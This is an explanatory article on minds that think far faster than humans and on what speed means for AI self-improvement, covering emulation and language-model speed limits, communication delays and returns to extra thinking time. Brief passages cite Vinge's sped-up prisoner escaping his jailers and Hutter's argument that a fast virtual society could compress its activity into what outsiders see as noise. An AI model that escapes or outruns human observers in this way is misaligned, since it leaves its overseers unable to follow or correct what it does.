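# Ultra-fast intelligence: how minds that think much faster than humans could change the pace of self-improvement

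## What it means for a mind to run fast

Ultra-fast intelligence is intelligence that works many times faster than a human brain. Discussions of it mostly concern minds that run as computer programs, because a program, unlike a brain, can be sped up by moving it to a faster machine. People can also copy and modify a program. The subject interests theorists of artificial intelligence chiefly because designing a mind takes thinking, so a mind that could do years of thinking in a day might improve itself, or its successors, at a matching pace.

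Some writers expect fast minds to lead to runaway self-improvement, while others expect them to spend most of their time waiting for slower things. Much of this disagreement depends on what speeds up and relative to what, so this section starts with the units.

### Clock time and subjective time

Clock time is time measured by an ordinary clock in the outside world. Subjective time is how long a human would need to do the thinking a mind has done. The term does not imply that the mind is conscious. The speed-up factor, written s, is subjective time divided by clock time. A human has s = 1, and a mind with s = 1,000 does 1,000 years of thinking in one year of clock time.

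| Speed-up factor (s) | Subjective time in one clock hour | In one clock day | In one clock year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 hours | 30 days | 30 years |
| 1,000 | about 42 days | about 2.7 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | about 114 years | about 2,700 years | 1 million years |

These figures count thinking round the clock. A full-time job takes perhaps 2,000 hours a year, so a mind with s = 1,000 that never rested would get through a human working year in two hours.

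In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that a mind at s = 10,000 could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and that at s = 1,000,000 it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. He also imagines that a mind at s = 10,000 would see a dropped teacup take several hours to reach the carpet. The blogger Milan reproduces the passage in *On the potential of superfast minds*. A one-metre fall lasts about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like 75 minutes at that speed rather than several hours, but the outside world would still look slow to such a mind.

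The speed-up factor describes a single mind's serial speed, which is how fast it gets through steps that must follow one another. Parallel copies are instances of the same mind running at the same time. If N copies each run at speed-up factor s, together they do N × s days of thinking in a clock day, so a thousand copies at human speed do as much thinking as one mind at s = 1,000. But the fast mind can get further, because it can carry one argument through a thousand days of consecutive steps while each copy has had only one day. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the forms of superintelligence, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one.

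### Emulations and artificial systems

Two kinds of mind could have a high s. One is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does. Building one would mean scanning the brain's structure and then reproducing its activity in software. An emulation's speed-up factor is a single number, because a model that runs a thousand times faster would remember, reason and daydream a thousand times faster. As of 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain.

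Artificial systems are programs built to do intellectual work without copying any particular brain. For these systems, the speed-up factor s varies with the task. A system may draft a report in seconds but fail at something a person does in ten minutes, so a figure for s means little unless the task is specified.

AI systems already do substantial work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, treats human-level artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as still ahead, possibly within a decade or less. But it lists substantial tasks that current systems have completed using a lot of computing, including translating a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and finding, checking and drafting repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. It describes the automation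 of AI research by AI as having "only just begun". The two-week figure alone doesn't show how much of the translation's pace came from one fast system and how much from many instances working at once, which is why serial speed and parallel copies need separate names.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence, only one of which is defined by greater speed. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom compares this difference in quality to the gap between humans and other animals, which suggests that no amount of extra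 time would close it.

The baker in *Superintelligence 5* can improve in similar ways, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Any of these can change without the others. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) proposes limiting an AI's hardware for safety, but concedes that a system held to human speed this way might still be qualitatively superintelligent.

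Subjective time fits the first two forms much better than the third. It measures thinking in human hours, and no number of human hours corresponds to an idea that no human would ever have. The claim that a mind does "a thousand years of research" in a year is about the quantity of research, at roughly human quality.

The three forms of superintelligence may still lead to one another. Bostrom distinguishes the tasks a superintelligence can do itself (its direct reach) from those it can do by first building something else (its indirect reach), and he holds that all three forms have the same indirect reach. For example, a mind that is only fast could in time design a better one, and a large, well-organised group could design a fast one. If he is right, speed alone would be enough to start self-improvement. But the pace of self-improvement depends on how long it takes one form to produce another,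 which his claim does not settle.

### How the idea developed

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), the British statistician Irving John Good considered a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in capability as improved systems build still better ones. In a line that appears in organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good*, he supposed that computers would reach perhaps a million times the pulse rate of the brain. But he also thought the machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", with a great many operations under way at once.

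Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of machine learning, modeled a research community in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). In his equations, artificial researchers join the human ones, and the cost of computing falls faster as the combined community grows. The community's size reaches infinity after a finite number of years, which he took as a sign that the equations break down near that point. Genewein and colleagues credit him with the first discussion, in connection with self-improving AI, of hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. The artificial researchers in his model become more numerous but do not think any faster.

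The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked what speed would be worth without better thinking. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used the name "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that simply runs fast, and "strong superhumanity" for something more than a raised clock rate. He did not belittle the weak kind. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would surely find a way out. He doubted all the same that it was the right model for what was coming:

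> Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?

Three years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on a futurist mailing list, described a version of the loop driven by speed. If the researchers who improve computers run on those computers, each improvement shortens the clock time to the next. This is a speed explosion, a runaway increase in how fast minds run, whether or not they become more intelligent. The economist Robin Hanson raised two objections on the same list in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Hanson, 1996). The first was that computer power is not the same as smartness. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) later described the scenario as an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible forecast.

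David Chalmers brought the subject into academic philosophy with a 2010 article that considered the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion together. He sorted the possible obstacles into classes, such as limits on intelligence, disasters, and unwillingness to go ahead. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter accepted most of that analysis in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), but thought it had not asked what exactly would explode and who would be able to notice.

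### Hutter's inside and outside views

Hutter imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world that runs on the same computers as they do. If the operators doubled the speed of everything, the inhabitants would think twice as fast, but their clocks and weather would speed up equally. A letter that took two days to arrive by the virtual calendar would still take two days. The inhabitants could detect the change only by observing the outside world, which would appear to slow down.

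Hutter then considers the limiting case, in which the computers speed up hyperbolically. Their inhabitants would experience an endless future in a finite amount of clock time, and the universe outside would seem to them to slow to a halt. He points out that this reverses what happens at a black hole, where a falling astronaut reaches the centre in finite time by their own watch, while a distant observer waits forever to see them cross the edge.

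People outside the virtual society can at first record it and play it back in slow motion, with a growing lag. Later their recording equipment falls behind, and they can follow only coarse statistics. Hutter also argues from information theory that the inhabitants have every reason to compress their data, and that perfectly compressed data look like random noise to anyone without the key. An explosion of speed might therefore happen without anyone witnessing an explosion of intelligence, since the insiders may feel nothing unusual while the outsiders see only noise.

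If the operators instead spend the extra computing power on more inhabitants, no individual gets faster, and Hutter expects each one's intelligence to stay bounded. The society may still produce more inventions per clock year because it is larger. Without extra computing power, he thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible even if the software improves. That judgement looks less secure now, because Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition has fallen about threefold a year. On a fixed set of machines, this has much the same effect as adding more machines. However, the researchers who achieved this had growing amounts of hardware to experiment on, so their progress is not a clean test of Hutter's claim about fixed computing power.

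A speed-up factor compares a fast mind's clock with a slower one, so it matters for self-improvement only where the fast mind interacts with something that still runs at the slower speed. Suppose a virtual town of engineers runs at s = 1,000. The engineers experience their own pace as ordinary, but people outside receive a thousand years' worth of designs every clock year, provided the work needs nothing from beyond the town. If the engineers order a part from a real factory, a one-week delivery means 19 years of waiting for them. Hutter separately considers how much a mind gains by thinking longer about the same information.

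### Thinking done and thinking felt

The argument does not require conscious machines, although talk of what the inhabitants "notice" can suggest otherwise. A chip works equally well whether or not its designer felt anything while designing it. Good's loop needs a machine that designs better machines, and Solomonoff's equations include the size of a research community and the price of computing, but no term for experience.

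Other writers include experience in their definitions, which is right for their purposes. Caviola and Saad (2025) were interested in welfare and rights, so their survey of 67 experts, *Futures with Digital Minds*, defined "digital minds" as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle and a 50% probability that someone will have created one by 2050. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system.

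The order in which AGI and digital minds arrive matters for the feedback argument, and 89% of the respondents thought digital minds were unlikely to come first. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already took digital minds seriously, but even in that group, most did not expect general intelligence to require machines that feel.

Some kinds of thinking might require experience. If so, a system without it would do less or worse research than a human in the same number of steps. The speed-up factor s already accounts for this loss, because it measures how much human-equivalent thinking gets done.

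## How fast a mind could run on a computer

The usual argument for very fast minds compares brain cells with computer chips. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second and sends signals at no more than about 120 metres a second. A modern processor switches a few billion times a second, and its signals travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. At two billion switches a second, a processor switches ten million times as often as a neuron fires, but a mind running on it would not necessarily think ten million times faster.

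### Why clock rate is not the speed of thought

The speed of a mind depends on how many steps a thought takes, one after another, and on how long each step lasts:

s = (steps in the brain × time per brain step) ÷ (steps in the machine × time per machine step)

Comparing clock rates accounts for how long each step takes but not how many steps are needed, so it wrongly treats one tick of a processor as equal to one firing of a neuron. A neuron combines signals from about a thousand other cells each time it fires, and a processor needs many ticks to do the same.

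Processors spend many of those ticks waiting for data. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online essay, gives figures for the A100, an NVIDIA chip for AI work. Reading from the chip's nearest data store takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. The shortest possible matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or some 6,300 ticks. A large language model does about 200 matrix multiplications in a row to produce a single word or part of a word.

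The brain also needs several steps to do anything useful, though surprisingly few. A person reacts to an event in about 0.3 seconds, and a neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so a reaction can involve only about 15 neurons in sequence. The brain gets so much done in 15 steps because billions of cells work at once. An emulation would copy this parallel structure, but a language model works differently, so it has to be timed separately.

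### Emulations and the cost of speed

In the chapter *Scales* of *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates how fast brain emulations could run. Circuit boards carry signals at about half the speed of light, while nerve fibres carry them at 0.5 to 120 metres a second. Signals in an emulation the size of a brain could therefore travel between one million and 300 million times faster, and a smaller emulation would gain more in proportion.

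The emulation must also calculate when each neuron fires. The fastest circuits in *Scales* switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, over 10 billion times faster than a neuron reacts. If a program could calculate a neuron's firing within 10,000 of these switching cycles, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain.

The figure of 10,000 cycles is only an illustration. Nobody knows how much of a neuron's chemistry an emulation would need to include, and a more detailed model would take more cycles. Ordinary processors are also much slower than the fastest known circuits. At three billion cycles a second, 10,000 cycles take 3.3 microseconds, which gives s = 6,000 instead of a million. *Scales* states that the million-fold figure depends on cheap energy and cooling.

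Hanson's argument about cost depends less on these numbers. He expects an em that runs twice as fast to cost about twice as much, up to a limit he calls the "top cheap" speed, because the brain's design is parallel. A circuit is so much faster than a neuron that it can simulate many neurons in turn. To double an em's speed, its operator can buy twice as many circuits and give each one half as many neurons. The circuits run no faster, so they don't waste the extra energy that chips do at higher clock rates. The method stops working when there are no more neurons to divide among the circuits, or when the circuits spend too long exchanging signals.

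Hanson thinks the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times faster or slower than a human. His blog post *Fast em bosses* suggests that above this range, each extra 1% of speed would add more than 1% to the cost, with a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed. Slowing an em down eventually stops saving money, because someone still has to pay to store its memories. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest worthwhile speed is one ten-billionth of human speed.

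Within the proportional range, a subjective year costs the same at any speed. A thousand ems at s = 1 would cost as much to run for a year as one em at s = 1,000. Hanson nevertheless expects the typical working em to run at about s = 1,000, far below the top cheap speed, partly because faster ems would notice delays when they talked across a city.

This technology does not exist. The claim about proportional cost seems safer than the specific speed estimates, because it relies mainly on the fact that brains do many slow things at once.

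### What limits the speed of a language model

People can already measure how fast language models run. These models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. As *How fast can an LLM go?* explains, a model can process all the tokens of a question in parallel, because they are all available at the start. But it has to write most answers one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) uses this fact to calculate the greatest speed a given chip could reach.

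Every token also passes through the layers of the network in order. A large model might have 100 layers with two large matrix multiplications in each. Extra hardware can speed up each multiplication, but each one must still wait for the result of the one before it.

The chip must also fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Most AI chips keep these in separate memory beside the processor, and reading them often takes longer than the arithmetic. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates in *Inference Economics of Language Models* that NVIDIA's H100 chip takes 24 milliseconds to read all 80 gigabytes of its memory. A model that filled the memory and used every weight for every token could therefore produce only about 42 tokens a second.

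Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*.

Dividing the weights among several chips cuts the reading time further, because each chip reads only its own share. But the chips then have to combine their results repeatedly as each token passes through the network. Epoch AI gives a minimum delay of 30 microseconds for one such exchange on a standard H100 machine, even for a one-byte message. With two exchanges in each of 100 layers, the delays would add up to 6 milliseconds per token, limiting the model to about 170 tokens a second. Epoch AI considers this delay crucial to understanding why companies do not run models much faster.

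Speculative decoding reduces the problem by using a quick method to predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in a single pass. Epoch AI finds that this can double the speed without raising the cost or lowering quality. Another approach is to stop generating tokens one at a time. *Fastest AI in 2026* (2026) describes Mercury 2, a model that refines several blocks of text simultaneously.

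### Many slow instances or a few fast ones

Reading the weights takes almost the same time whether the chip is serving one user or hundreds. Steinhardt (2022), in *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, gives the example of a small 16-layer network on an A100. Reading its half-gigabyte of weights takes 330 microseconds, while the arithmetic for one input takes only 1.6 microseconds, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle over 99% of the time. If the chip processes 256 inputs together, it reads the weights once for all of them and finishes in about 400 microseconds, so each user waits only about a fifth longer.

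Adding users to a batch barely slows generation until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. In the worked example in *How fast can an LLM go?*, this happens at about 295 tokens per batch, and any further users slow everyone down.

An operator who wants faster answers can do the opposite, dividing the model among more chips and serving fewer users at once. Each chip then has less work to do for each token, but it also spends more time idle. In Steinhardt's model, accepting k times lower utilisation (the share of the chips' arithmetic capacity in use) makes each instance k² times faster. The same hardware can then run only 1/k³ as many instances. If it started with 1,000 instances, the choices would be:

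| k | Instances | Speed of each instance | Total work compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1× | 100% |
| 2 | 125 | 4× | 50% |
| 5 | 8 | 25× | 20% |
| 10 | 1 | 100× | 10% |

An operator of Hanson's ems could therefore exchange copies for speed within the ems' proportional range and lose no thinking overall, whereas the same exchange with language models reduces total thinking by a factor of k. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, from *Situational Awareness*, uses Steinhardt's formula in a scenario where 100 million automated researchers at 5 times human speed become about a million at 100 times human speed. That would give up roughly four-fifths of their combined thinking, which makes sense only if serial speed is worth much more than extra copies.

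The real price is probably higher, because Steinhardt's formula ignores the fixed delays between chips. Epoch AI agrees that without those delays, each doubling of the cost per token would make a model four times faster, but the delays eventually stop extra spending from making it any faster.

vLLM (2026), the project behind an open-source program for running language models, reports both ends of the trade-off on one system. Running the model Qwen 3.5 397B, it gave a single user 163 tokens a second. With 256 requests in progress at once, it completed 7.33 requests a second. To complete requests at that rate one at a time, at 163 tokens a second, it would have had to keep each answer to about 22 tokens, or one short sentence. For answers of any useful length, serving many users together produced far more text.

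Chip designers can improve this trade-off. Cerebras makes each of its processors from an entire silicon wafer and puts fast memory on the wafer. According to *Cerebras*, an article about the company, this memory delivers weights much faster than the separate memory most AI chips use, but takes up more space and costs more. The wafer also has no spare area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). All the users of a model can share one copy of its weights, but each user's conversation needs its own memory, so long conversations reduce the number of users a wafer can serve.

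### Measured speeds in 2026

Estimates of the maximum speed have become outdated. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calculated that a large model could generate at most about 50 tokens a second, and concluded that AI systems did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense. It assumed that each token required 200 multiplications in sequence, each taking the 100 microseconds needed to use the chip efficiently. At the A100's minimum of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same sequence would take 0.9 milliseconds, allowing about 1,100 tokens a second. Steinhardt had reached a similar figure of 0.7 milliseconds per token for a model with 160 multiplications in sequence, though achieving that speed would have required hundreds or thousands of chips.

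AI services in 2026 run well above 50 tokens a second. DeepSeek V4 Pro writes 78 tokens a second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) lists independent measurements by the company Artificial Analysis as of June 2026. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash produced 222 tokens a second and Mercury 2 produced 1,075.

Specialised chips run much larger models at similar speeds. Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights, reached 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. myainews' *Cerebras Runs Trillion-Parameter AI Model Nearly 7x Faster Than GPU Clouds* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis verified this speed and that it was 23 times the median for that model. The fastest measurement here is for a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, on the Groq 3 LPX chip. NVIDIA, which sells the chip, reports that Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431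 tokens a second.

OpenAI began offering a fast version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to selected customers in August 2026, also on Cerebras chips. OpenAI claims it produces up to 750 tokens a second, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026). On its website, Cerebras claims that the extra speed does not affect quality (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*). Both companies have something to sell, so their claims deserve less weight than the independent measurements.

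Faster models have sometimes produced worse work. The software developer Willison asked OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which generates over 1,000 tokens a second, and the slower GPT-5.3 Codex to draw a pelican. The slower model's drawing was much better. One drawing is weak evidence, but when a faster model does worse work, its token rate overstates its speed-up factor.

### From tokens to a speed-up factor

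Converting these speeds into a value of s requires an assumption about how many tokens a human thinks per second. Situational Awareness assumes 100 tokens a minute, a rough guess based on the pace of a person's internal monologue. Epoch AI puts human reading speed at about 10 tokens a second, which is six times as fast. The table uses both rates.

| System | Tokens per second | s if a human thinks 100 tokens a minute | s if a human thinks 10 tokens a second |
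|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 47 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | 133 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast (company maximum) | 750 | 450 | 75 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 589 | 98 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 2,059 | 343 |

These conversions could be wrong by much more than the factor of six between the columns. They assume that a model makes as much progress per token as a person does per token of thought. Models that reason before answering can write thousands of tokens on a problem that a person solves with a short train of thought. If a model needs ten times as many tokens as a person to reach an equally good answer, its true s is a tenth of the value in the table. The token rate also leaves out time the model spends waiting for searches or other programs.

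A model's writing rate can also understate its speed, because a model can take in a long document in parallel, while a person would need hours to read it. People do much of their thinking without words, so nobody really knows what the human rate should be.

A computer that does arithmetic billions of times faster than a person can still be slower at chess. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* recalls that in 1997 a chess program on a home computer needed orders of magnitude more thinking time than the best human players to match them. Its speed-up factor at that standard of play was therefore well below 1.

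A better comparison would time people and models on the same task and require equally good results. Until someone does that across a wide range of work, the table supports only a loose conclusion: where a large model can match human work token for token, its serial speed is probably tens to hundreds of times human speed. Even the highest value in the table is well below the s = 10,000 at which Bostrom imagined a mind writing a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

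### Physical limits

Physics allows much faster machines. Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) reviews the limits. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a physical system to change from one distinct state to another, and the more energy the system has, the shorter this time can be. In principle, a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, but its matter would have to be in a state like that of a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang.

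The limits for ordinary matter are lower. Semiconductor and optical devices can switch in about a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. Molecular devices could be faster, but above about 10¹⁵ changes a second, the energy involved exceeds that of the chemical bonds and the device starts to break up. Sandberg estimates that computers in 2018 were about 100,000 times slower than this limit.

At 10¹⁵ steps a second, the 10,000 steps in Hanson's example would take 10 picoseconds. If an emulation updated its neurons at this rate, s would be about two billion, the same order of magnitude as Hanson's suggested ceiling of a billion. This calculation leaves out the heat the machine would produce and the distance its signals would have to travel.

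No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so parts of a computer that must exchange signals within a certain time have to be close enough for light to make the trip. For an emulation at s = 1,000,000, the 20 milliseconds a neuron takes to react become 20 nanoseconds. Light travels 6 metres in that time, so the hardware could fill a room. At s = 1,000,000,000, the distance shrinks to 6 millimetres. If any two neurons had to be able to exchange a signal within one reaction time, the hardware for the whole brain could be no more than 6 millimetres across, and its operators would have to remove the heat it produced in that space.

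Large artificial systems have the same problem. In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one participant proposes giving every connection in a neural network its own multiplying circuit. Another calculates that 10¹⁵ of these circuits would cover about two square kilometres of silicon. Light takes over 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a clock shared by the whole system could tick only about 300,000 times a second. Designers could instead give each chip its own clock, but signals between distant chips would take just as long.

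### Waiting for a reply

Computers may become many orders of magnitude faster, but the speed of light prevents messages from doing the same. Sandberg points out that radio signals already travel at nearly that speed, and signals in optical fibre at about 70% of it. To a mind that thinks s times faster than a human, a message seems to take s times as long as it does in clock time.

A signal's round trip through optical fibre between two places 10,500 kilometres apart takes at least about 100 milliseconds. People hardly notice this delay, but at s = 1,000 it lasts 100 subjective seconds, and at s = 1,000,000 it lasts 100,000 subjective seconds, or about 28 hours.

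| Distance | Round trip in clock time | At s = 1,000 | At s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 metres | 0.14 microseconds | 0.14 milliseconds | 0.14 seconds |
| 15 kilometres | 0.14 milliseconds | 0.14 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| 10,500 kilometres | 100 milliseconds | 100 seconds | 28 hours |
| Earth to Moon (by radio) | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 30 days |

Hanson estimates that brain emulations (ems) running 1,000 times faster than humans would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light covers that distance and back in 0.1 milliseconds, or a tenth of a subjective second, which is fast enough for natural conversation. Ems running a million times faster than humans would need to be within 15 metres, so only those in the same room or small building could talk normally.

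Two engineers running at s = 1,000 on different continents would each experience a wait of over a minute and a half for an answer to the simplest question, so they would do better to send long messages than to talk. At s = 1,000,000, the wait would feel like more than a day. By then, the engineer who asked might have solved the problem alone, or done a day's work on a wrong assumption.

Fast minds would also have trouble sharing data. A connection that carries a billion bits per clock second provides only a thousand bits per subjective second at s = 1,000,000, slower than a telephone modem of the 1990s. Sandberg notes that internet bandwidth has grown slightly more slowly than computing power, so it makes sense to accumulate data locally. Fast minds would have even more reason to store whole libraries this way.

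Sandberg compares the effect on organisations to the problem of governing an empire. Rulers cannot control a province if rebels there can establish themselves before the rulers hear of the revolt and send an army. One solution is to let local governors act without waiting for orders. Groups of fast minds would have a similar reason to decentralise. Distant research teams would have to choose their own next steps, and they would probably duplicate some work and produce designs that did not fit together.

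The minds could instead move closer together. An emulation or an AI system can send a copy of itself to a distant colleague's computer, so that they exchange messages locally and face the long-distance delay only when the copy is sent and when it returns. The minds could also slow down. *Fast em bosses* predicts that ems who often talk to each other would settle on similar speeds, and that the fastest would have to slow down as cities and firms spread over larger areas.

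How much the delay matters depends on the work. A project that divides into large, independent parts needs few messages, and scholars once collaborated by letter despite delays of weeks. Designing a complicated program or a new chip takes far more discussion, because a change to one part affects the others. For a large software project of this kind, Hanson suggests in his blog post having a single very fast em write the whole program.

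## What one mind gains from more thinking time

A faster mind does more thinking in a clock day, but the extra thinking may achieve little, as Vinge suggested with his sped-up dog. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a fuller version of the same essay, adds that the result might be different if someone had "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind first. The new ability would then come from the rewiring, and the speed would only multiply it.

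The usual reply is that humans, unlike the dog, can already prove theorems and do science. Human researchers produced all of existing science at s = 1, and more years of the same kind of thinking would presumably produce more. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years, mostly alone, before he announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. At s = 1,000, seven years pass in about two and a half clock days, and a 40-year research career passes in about 15. A mind with Wiles's ability could finish the proof in days without having any thought that a human couldn't have.

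But Wiles needed other people. He began after a colleague had shown that the theorem would follow from a different conjecture, and he later used a technique that other mathematicians had only recently developed. A reviewer then found a gap in his proof, which took about another year to close. A mind that did all this work in two and a half days could use only what other people already knew when it started.

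The examples of the dog and the mathematician are compatible because speed gives a mind more of the kind of thinking it can already do. The value of speed for self-improvement therefore depends on whether human-level thinking is enough to design a better mind. Human researchers already improve AI systems, so it is enough for some of the steps, but nobody knows whether it is enough for all of them.

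### More reasoning, less information

Hutter analyses a sped-up mind as an agent that receives observations from its environment and responds with actions. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but receives fewer observations per hour of thought, so its decisions become better reasoned but less informed. Speeding up only the environment has the opposite effect, and to the agent it is the same as being slowed down. Hutter compares this to very slow colleagues suddenly starting to answer promptly.

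Suppose a researcher receives one experimental result every clock day. At s = 1, the researcher has one day to think about each result. At s = 1,000, the researcher has about 2.7 subjective years, but still receives 365 results per clock year. Measured by an outside clock, the fast researcher loses nothing and makes better decisions, because it has the same information and more time to think. However, each subjective hour of thinking achieves less, because results arrive 1,000 times less often in subjective time.

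Hutter suspects that a fixed amount of information limits what an agent can do, though he is less sure of this than of the opposite limit, on how much information a slow agent can use. For example, someone who tosses a coin 100 times can estimate its chance of landing heads to within about 5 percentage points. Halving that error takes 400 tosses, and no amount of thought about the first 100 will reduce it.

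Anytime algorithms are methods that give better answers the longer they run. Hutter notes that in well-defined search and planning problems, some of them reach the best possible answer if they have unlimited computing power. In more realistic problems, which usually involve learning, they stop improving before they reach it. The exception is AIXI, a theoretical agent that would make the best possible decision in any situation, but nobody can build it because it needs infinite computing power.

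On this analysis, mathematical proof should gain the most from speed, because a precisely stated problem usually contains everything needed to solve it. Programming comes close, since a programmer can work out much of what a program will do by reading it. But the computer running the program does not speed up with the programmer. At s = 1,000, a one-minute test lasts nearly 17 subjective hours, so a fast programmer would probably reason more and test less than a human does.

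More thinking time helps engineering design as far as existing theory allows. An engineer can calculate the stresses in a steel bridge before anyone builds it, but cannot calculate the strength of a new alloy so reliably. Thinking time helps planning as long as the facts behind the plan hold, but it helps less when the plan depends on how other people will react. It helps least with questions that depend on data nobody has collected, such as whether a drug causes harm after ten years of use. AI research combines work that gains from thinking time, such as derivations and programming, with experiments that researchers have to wait for.

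### What chess programs gain from time

Games are a simpler case than research, because the rules are fixed and the board shows all the information. In tic-tac-toe, a player who knows the best strategy gains nothing from more time. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to examine every line of play to the end of the game, but no computer can carry it out. In 2012, Hutter thought the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not enough for a perfect Go player. A chess program can therefore keep improving with more time without ever reaching perfection.

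The improvement is slow because the number of positions grows rapidly with each move of depth. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead (counting each player's turn as a move) multiplies the work by about 30. A program that examined every possibility would need almost a million times as long to see four moves further. With alpha-beta pruning, a standard method of skipping moves that cannot affect the choice, the same increase in time would add at most eight moves. Depth grows with the logarithm of thinking time, so each tenfold increase in time adds about the same number of moves.

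Even so, enough speed can make up for poor judgement. IBM's Deep Blue judged individual chess positions more crudely than a grandmaster would, but it examined about 200 million of them a second, and in 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. This worked because a chess program can list every legal move, so the best move is always among those it considers, and it can check from the rules whether it has won. Speed would not help Vinge's dog in the same way, because a dog has no list of possible theorems to search through and could not recognise a proof if it came across one.

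Whether returns look steady or explosive also depends on the scale used to measure them. Hutter imagines a chess program whose skill rises at a constant rate from 0 to a perfect score of 1. If its skill is I, then 1/(1 − I) describes the same progress but goes to infinity as the program nears perfection. He finds the first scale more plausible, since a program at 0.999 plays almost as well as a perfect one. Scale also matters in tests of language models, because a percentage score cannot rise above 100 and must eventually flatten even if the model's ability does not.

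### Language models with more time to reason

Researchers can give a language model more thinking time by letting it produce more tokens before it answers. The model can use those tokens to make many separate attempts at the same problem, but it resembles a single mind with more time only when it uses them on one line of work, where each step builds on the last.

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches on 456 hard programming competition problems. In the first, a model with 36 billion weights wrote a program, checked it, and rewrote it in response to its own criticism, for up to 16 rounds. In the second, the model wrote up to 16 programs independently and submitted the one that scored highest on its checks. The researchers also tried running 16 of the refinement processes in parallel.

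| Method | Tokens per problem (approximate) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
| Separate attempts | 160,000 | 45% |
| Successive refinement | 160,000 | 49% |
| Successive refinement | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 lines of refinement at once | 7.6 million | 61% |

Refinement beat separate attempts at every budget, because the model could correct specific mistakes instead of starting again. But refinement stopped improving results at about 500,000 tokens. At the two human rates used earlier, 10 tokens a second and 100 tokens a minute, that much thought takes between 14 and 83 hours. Going from 55% to 61% then took 15 times as many tokens, and that gain came from adding lines of work rather than extending one.

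The model was limited partly by its ability to recognise a correct answer. In a test with an earlier version, at least one of eight separate attempts was right for about 54% of the problems, but the model picked a right one for only 48%. The final system's 61% matches the share of problems for which at least one of 16 single attempts by the underlying model produced a correct program. Much of the extra thinking may therefore have gone into finding good answers that the model could already produce. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that, on a wider range of tasks, the gains from longer work also levelled off for ten leading models, and the models often failed to choose the right answer from their own separate attempts.

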